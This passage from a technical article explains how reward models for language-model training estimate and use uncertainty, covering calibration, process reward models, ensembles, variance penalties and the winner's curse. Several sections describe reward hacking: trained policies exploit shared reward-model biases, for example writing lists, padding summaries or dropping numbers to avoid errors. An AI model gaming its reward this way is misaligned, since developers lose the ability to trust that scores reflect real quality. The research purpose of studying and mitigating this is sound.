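However, the score favours confidence rather strongly. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports no uncertainty gets 0.98 − 0.36 = 0.62. A model with the same accuracy that is confident about half of its right verdicts and none of its wrong ones gets only 0.49, although its uncertainty would be far more useful for catching errors. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs and may not suit every use.

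#### Results

For two representative models, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. Across all the settings, the bound error typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. The methods may be similar partly because the selected settings had to have an ECE of at most 0.05 and a bound error of at most 0.01 on validation data.

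The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored lower than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from plain Qwen3, where adapters and dropout beat them. Larger models also scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it.

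The comparison is little help in choosing a loss, because all four methods train on the same Bradley-Terry loss, with different penalties and ways of computing the reward. It also doesn't test whether a reported variance matches the disagreement between people, since none of the methods has a variance head and the tests use only which response won.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution as a language model writes it. Developers often read the score as the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. That chance is unusually easy to check, because they can have the language model finish the solution several times from the same step and count the correct answers.

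In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this for six language models and found that leading process reward models were too optimistic, especially about weak models and hard problems. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the ECE of one such model ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

If a system uses the estimated chance of success to decide how many solutions to sample, overestimates make it sample too few. At an estimated 50% chance per attempt, seven attempts should give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. If the true chance is 10%, seven attempts give only a 52% chance, and reaching 99% takes 44. In an experiment on easier competition problems, a system using an uncalibrated reward model stopped after about one attempt and reached 76% accuracy. With a calibrated model, it reached 86% using 31% of the 64-attempt budget, almost the same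 accuracy as with the full budget.

#### Repair by quantile regression

Park and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and trained it with the pinball loss on solutions to 500 problems. On AIME, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the predicted median fell to between 0.004 and 0.10.

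Standard corrections did not work as well on AIME, because they give the same new value to every step that had the same old score. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the model's log-odds by one constant. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance on easy problems and a 20% chance on hard ones, then with an even mixture of the two it would be corrected to 0.5, which is wrong for both. The new output layer uses the model's internal representation, so it can correct the same score differently on easy and hard problems.

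The ECE overstates some of the improvement. The lowest error, 0.004, was for a 1-billion-parameter model that solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems on its first attempt, so always reporting zero would have worked about as well. Park and colleagues warn that grouped metrics can give a good score to a model that always reports the average. When they counted every group equally, the error for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, while the ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so the few confident predictions were probably still far too high.

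The quantiles also include noise from the small number of repeated attempts. If a step has exactly a 50% chance of success and the label is the share of correct answers in eight attempts, the 10% quantile of that label is 0.25. A model that learned this quantile perfectly would appear uncertain about the chance of success, even though that chance is fixed at 50%.

#### Later attempts

Quantile regression worked much less well in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). With 11 quantiles, it still left an ECE of 0.42 to 0.55 on AIME for the same reward model and language models. The uncorrected errors were also higher there (0.57 to 0.77), so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the repair may not carry over to new problems.

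Separately trained quantiles can also cross, so that the reported 90% quantile is lower than the 80% one. The proposed alternative, conditional optimal transport, learns a single rising curve from which a developer can read any quantile. Its ECE on AIME ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. For the two strongest reasoning models, its ECE was only slightly lower than that of quantile regression (0.40 against 0.42, and 0.42 against 0.43).

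*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains an ensemble on 80% of the data and a second network on the remaining 20% to interpret the ensemble's output. This method beat quantile regression on every benchmark tested. Three standard corrections again did worse than quantile regression on most metrics.

### Step 5: repeating the tests on new kinds of data

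A reward model may be well calibrated on one kind of response but not on another. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses. Calibration was strongly but not perfectly related to accuracy. The relationship was weakest for mathematics and for prompts with precise constraints, possibly because a small error there can make a good-looking response completely wrong.

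Reading a raw score as a probability is especially risky because training on comparisons does not fix the zero point of the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function to single scores from a strong Bradley-Terry reward model. The resulting probabilities averaged 0.90, but 47% of the answers were correct.

A correction fitted in one domain sometimes helps in another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers and applied it to four other domains. It lowered their own judge's expected calibration error (ECE) in all four, for example from 0.118 to 0.088 on difficult science questions. But it raised the ECE of an ordinary judge built on the same language model in all four domains, for example from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. Their own judge's ECE on code was still 0.142 after the mathematics correction. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled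 code answers reduced it to 0.090.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves with a small example that unlabelled data from the new domain cannot guarantee a correction to the judge's reported uncertainty. If all the new answers look the same to the judge, the unlabelled data are identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. The judge must therefore report the same probability of being correct in both cases, and it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

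A few labels can help a great deal. The same study tested eight small judges on every pairing of eight domains and counted how often a correction made the Brier score worse:

| Correction | 24 labels from another domain | 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (two numbers) | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling (one number) | 13% | 9% |

With so few labels, the simpler correction was safer, and labels from the new domain helped in both cases. Recalibration also changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. When the researchers accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share they accepted from 74% to 37% and made the decisions worse overall. Developers who recalibrate a model should therefore choose its thresholds again, using labels from the domain where they will use the model.

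## Using the uncertainty while training a policy

The tests in the previous section use a fixed set of responses. During training, the policy keeps writing new ones, and the reward model's scores determine which kinds become more common. A variance that passed every test can still be wrong for the responses that training favours.

Developers use the variance in five main ways. The table applies each to a response with a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1.

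| Use | Effect on this response | What must be right about the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a penalty | A penalty of half the variance lowers the score to 1.5 | Its size, in the units of the scores |
| Taking a low quantile | The 10% quantile of a normal distribution gives a score of 0.72 | The spread relative to the gaps between means |
| Filtering out the most uncertain half | Training ignores the response if it falls in that half | Only the ranking |
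| Down-weighting by 1/variance | It counts a quarter as much as a response with a variance of 0.25 | The ratios between variances |
| Sending the most uncertain cases to a stronger judge | The judge's verdict replaces the score | Only the ranking |

### How large a penalty should be

Reinforcement learning usually maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response has a reward 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of 7.4 with β = 1 and by a factor of 55 with β = 0.5.

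To decide what r should be when the reward is uncertain, Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent. The reward model reports a distribution p over the possible rewards, and the opponent replaces it with a less favourable distribution Q. Moving away from p costs the opponent β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

minimum over Q of (average of r under Q) + β × KL(Q, p)

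The opponent's best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β) and rescale. Substituting this choice gives

effective reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

If p is normal with mean m and variance v, the average inside the logarithm is exp(−m/β + v/(2β²)), so

effective reward = m − v/(2β)

The coefficient β scales two penalties in this argument, one for moving the policy and one for the opponent. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity and note that they need not be. The minus sign is also a choice. If we average e^(r/β) over the possible rewards without an opponent, the same steps lead to m + v/(2β), and uncertainty raises the score.

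#### Three older rules as special cases

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a chosen multiple of the variance. All three follow from the effective reward. Suppose four reward models give a response a 3 and a fifth gives it −2, so that the mean is 2 and the variance is 4:

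| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, −2. The normal approximation gives the third rule, with a multiple of 1/(2β). At small β, this approximation can fall far below any ensemble member's score.

The small values of β common in practice make 1/(2β) large. Coste and colleagues had good results with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula gives a multiple of 50, but they report using a multiple of 0.1 in reinforcement learning. Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by 71%. With a multiple of 50 and a variance of 0.1, the penalty would be 5, give or take 3.5, which could easily outweigh real differences in quality. I would use 1/(2β) to understand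 the penalty, but choose the multiple by experiment.

### Why an unfixed scale changes the winner

A reward model trained only on comparisons has no fixed unit, and a penalty on the variance depends on the unit. Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and response B has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Doubling both means and both standard deviations explains the same votes equally well, but it changes which response the policy learns to prefer:

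| Penalty | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the variance | 1.5 | 1.375 | A |
| Half the variance, after doubling | 2 | 2.5 | B |
| Half the standard deviation | 1.5 | 1.25 | A |
| Half the standard deviation, after doubling | 3 | 2.5 | A |

Doubling the reward scale doubles the means but quadruples the variance, so the penalty becomes more severe. Doubling β would restore the original order, so the right β depends on the reward scale, which the comparisons do not determine.

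Like a low quantile, a penalty on the standard deviation keeps the order of responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't correct for differences in scale between prompts. If one prompt's rewards have twice the scale of another's, they pull the policy twice as hard against the same KL penalty.

In an ensemble, the free constant on each prompt can also distort the lowest-score rule. Suppose one member scores A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 10 and 12. The first member gives the lowest score for both responses, so the second member's higher score for B has no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that such constants make the minimum and the median meaningless, so they add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

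### Why selection defeats calibration

Even a correct variance on a fixed scale can mislead a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring response. Suppose the true scores of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's errors have the same distribution and are independent of the true scores, and the model correctly reports an error variance of 1 for every response.

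The estimated scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 estimates averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.5. Errors account for half of the variance in the estimates, so on average they also account for half of the highest estimate. The chosen response therefore has an average estimated score of 2.5 but an average true score of 1.25. With 64 candidates, these averages are 3.3 and 1.7.

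An interval extending 1.645 on either side of the estimate contains the true score for 90% of all responses, but for only about 70% of the chosen ones. Subtracting a penalty doesn't help here, because it lowers all 16 estimates by the same amount.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the average overstatement:

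(share of the estimates' variance due to error) × (standard deviation of the estimates) × (average maximum of N standard normal draws)

In our example, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25. Accepting every response above a threshold has a similar effect. If a response is truly 1 point below the threshold and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the error averages 1.53 when the response passes.

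#### Shrinkage and its assumption

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average:

adjusted score = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − μ)

Here μ and τ² are the mean and variance of the true scores, and s² is the error variance of this estimate. In the example, the factor is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the winner's 2.5 becomes 1.25, which is correct on average. *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, uses the same formula to correct its measured gain of 29.4%.

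When the error variances differ, shrinkage can change which estimate is highest. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6. Unlike a penalty, shrinkage raises uncertain scores that are below average. An estimate of −3 with an error variance of 3 becomes −0.75, but subtracting half the variance would make it −4.5.

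Shrinkage assumes that the true scores come from one normal distribution with a known mean and variance, and that the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and known variances. This can be a reasonable approximation for 16 responses from one policy to one prompt. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) relax some of these conditions and construct intervals for the winner that are valid even when the candidates' errors depend on each other.

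Neither remedy corrects the reward model's systematic errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate and calibrated on past data, but whose top-rated option is worth nothing. Similarly, a reward model trained on answers of up to 500 words might learn that longer answers are better, and score a rambling 5,000-word answer even higher.

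Reinforcement learning magnifies such errors. Because the best policy multiplies probabilities by e^(r/β), an error of 1 in the reward multiplies a response's weight by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor. It also proves that averaging more and more reward models removes the independent part of their errors. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one trained on the biased average.

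### Ensembles against reward hacking

The early experiments on ensembles show both sides of this result. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its labels, and the models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

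In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final true score by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it, compared with the average single model. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, in which the true score falls while the estimated score rises. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty prevented this.

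In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the final policy. With noisy labels, the variance among the models rose about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised their mean reward, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalised policy was evidently avoiding responses on which the models disagreed.

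However, this design favours ensembles because randomly reversed labels don't give the five models a shared bias, while the biases of human annotators can.

#### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy. But two reward models built on different pretrained models gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

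They then built ensembles of five. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the selected responses with those of the starting policy:

| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models fine-tuned from one pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The ensembles in the table average the scores. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score was slightly better than averaging only for smaller models on this task. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging out errors, not from using the spread of the scores.

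Even separately pretrained reward models shared mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat policy on an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

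All the members scored these habits highly, so the spread of their scores could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty can be high near the boundary between good and bad responses, but a policy can produce responses far from the training data, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

### Penalties from the last layer

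Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the cost of an ensemble by calculating uncertainty from a single reward model's last layer:

uncertainty = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

Here e is the list of features that the last layer receives for the response, the sum runs over all responses in the training data, λ is a small constant, and b sets the overall size. The justification assumes an infinitely wide network.

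Like the Bayesian linear head, the formula gives unfamiliar features high uncertainty. But it can be too confident, because it adds up the features of single responses, whereas that head uses the differences within each pair. If both responses in every training pair had the same tone, the votes would contain no information about which tone people prefer, but tone would still count as a well-studied feature in M.

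To test the formula, Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true scores and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its judgments. As they trained a policy against the smaller model, the formula's uncertainty rose along with the gap between the two models' scores. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models had a similar correlation with this gap. With three 3-billion-parameter models, the correlation was much weaker, and on summaries it was negative.

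#### One worst case for the whole batch

Penalising each response separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose the last layer's weight on humour could be anything between −1 and 1, and one response has a humour feature of 1 while another has −1. The first response scores worst when the weight is −1 and the second when it is 1, so penalising both for their worst cases assumes two incompatible reward models.

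Zhang, Ton and colleagues propose AdvPO, a training method that searches for the single set of weights that is worst for the policy on average. It also measures the policy's reward relative to reference responses, such as good answers written by people, which keeps the worst case from being too pessimistic.

They compared policies trained on human preferences, using GPT-4 and human labellers as judges. The table gives the win rate minus the loss rate in percentage points:

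| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate last-layer penalties against ordinary PPO | 6.5 | 20 |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 11 | 57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 6 | 57 |
| AdvPO against penalties from three 7B models | 7.4 | 27 |

On summaries, AdvPO beat its own version without reference responses by the same margin as it beat ordinary PPO. This suggests that the worst-case search alone helped little on this task and that most of the gain came from the reference responses. But AdvPO also beat a version of PPO that used reference responses, so the uncertainty seems to help when combined with them.

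### Conformal intervals as noise weights

GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, can give a single wrong score a lot of influence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. The reward model gives a good, brief answer an 8 and mistakenly gives a wordy, repetitive one a 20. The group's average is 9, so the good answer gets a training signal of −0.15 and the repetitive one gets 1.66.

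Their method reduces the weight of uncertain scores in two steps. A reward model first learns many quantiles of the ratings with the pinball loss. The developer then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to decide how wide the intervals must be. For each held-out response, the method counts how many neighbouring quantile bands it needs to cover the actual rating. It then uses the smallest number of bands that covers about 90% of the held-out ratings. During policy training, the width of a response's interval determines a noise variance, and the response's training signal gets the weight

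signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance, with a floor just above zero. If the rewards in a group have a variance of 3 and each has a noise variance of 1, the signal variance is 2 and the weight is 2/3.

The formula that converts interval width to noise appears to contain a mistake. It divides the full width by 1.645, but a 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. This doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. In the example, the noise variance would become 4, the signal variance would fall to its floor, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the group.

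#### What the coverage guarantee assumes

Conformal prediction guarantees that the intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average, without assuming a normal distribution. But it assumes that the new responses are exchangeable with the held-out ones, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Training a policy breaks this assumption because its responses drift away from that pool. Selecting responses with high scores breaks it even if the policy stays the same.

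The weights also require each interval to have the right coverage for its own response, not just on average across responses. Pan and colleagues prove that this holds approximately with enough held-out data, if the learned quantiles become accurate and each response's ratings have a single peak. A response that people either love or hate violates the last condition. And since the intervals cover individual ratings, they are wide for divisive responses even when the model predicts the average rating accurately, so the method would down-weight a reliable estimate of the average.

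Pan and colleagues test only the reward model and leave policy training to future work, although they state in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking. On *HelpSteer*, the mean squared error was 0.387 for the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.611 for a random half scored by an ordinary reward model and 0.396 for the best competing method. The interval widths therefore help to rank responses by how reliable their scores are.

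### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger judge can replace a doubtful score with a better one, whereas a penalty can only make training more cautious about it. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 comparisons. The model reads both responses together and predicts the gap between them, which avoids the arbitrary constant that can be added to separate scores. Its uncertainty comes from a last layer similar to the Bayesian linear head and grows as a pair becomes less like the training data.

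Xu and colleagues send a pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, when the reward model's epistemic uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. They deliberately leave expected disagreement between people out of this decision, because a stronger judge cannot resolve differences in taste.

They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore differences in style:

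| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge recovered most of its accuracy advantage over the reward model. On ordinary chat prompts, using the two together was more accurate (98.3%) than using the reward model (95.8%) or the judge (95.5%) alone. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the number of calls understates the time spent on them. But on RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs took less time than sending a random 24.1% (245 seconds against 361) and gave higher accuracy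 (89.2% against 88.2%).

The benefit for a trained policy was smaller. Without the judge, the policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge during training, about 18% of the total, raised this to 29.8%, and sending a similar share at random raised it to 28.5%. When the judge saw only about 6.5% of the pairs, the policy won 28.9% with the most uncertain pairs and 26.5% with random ones. Random calls to a better judge should not make a policy worse, yet 26.5% is below the result without the judge, so differences of one or two points could be partly chance.

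### Separating a better policy from a correct variance

Random routing is a useful comparison because it separates the effect of the uncertainty estimates from the effect of having a better judge. Most of the other experiments lack a similar comparison. Policies improved when developers used the variances from URM, PURM and the two-anchor model, and RAPO reduced the risk of a worse policy, but none of these results shows that the variances were correct.

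A wrong variance can help by restraining the policy. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and a broken variance head outputs a number proportional to length. Subtracting that number from the reward would improve the policy, although it measures neither disagreement nor ignorance. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked about equally well, so a variance several times too large or too small might have worked as well in their experiments.

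Correct variances can also fail to help. In the best-of-16 example, the reported variances were all correct but equal, so penalizing uncertainty could not change the choice.

To test whether the variance is informative, a developer can shuffle the variances among the responses to each prompt and train a second policy. The average penalty stays the same, but it no longer depends on how uncertain the reward model is about each response. If the second policy does as well as the first, the benefit came from the overall penalty rather than from which responses were penalized most. The developer can also train a third policy without the variance, using a KL penalty strong enough to keep it as close to the starting policy as the first, to see whether this simpler restraint also works.

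Checking whether the variance is correct requires human ratings of the policy's own responses. At several points during training, the developer can collect new ratings for a random sample of responses and for a sample of the highest-scoring ones, then compare the reward model's squared errors with its reported variances. If the average ratio of squared error to reported variance climbs well above 1 among the highest-scoring responses, the developer should stop training and collect new labels for such responses.
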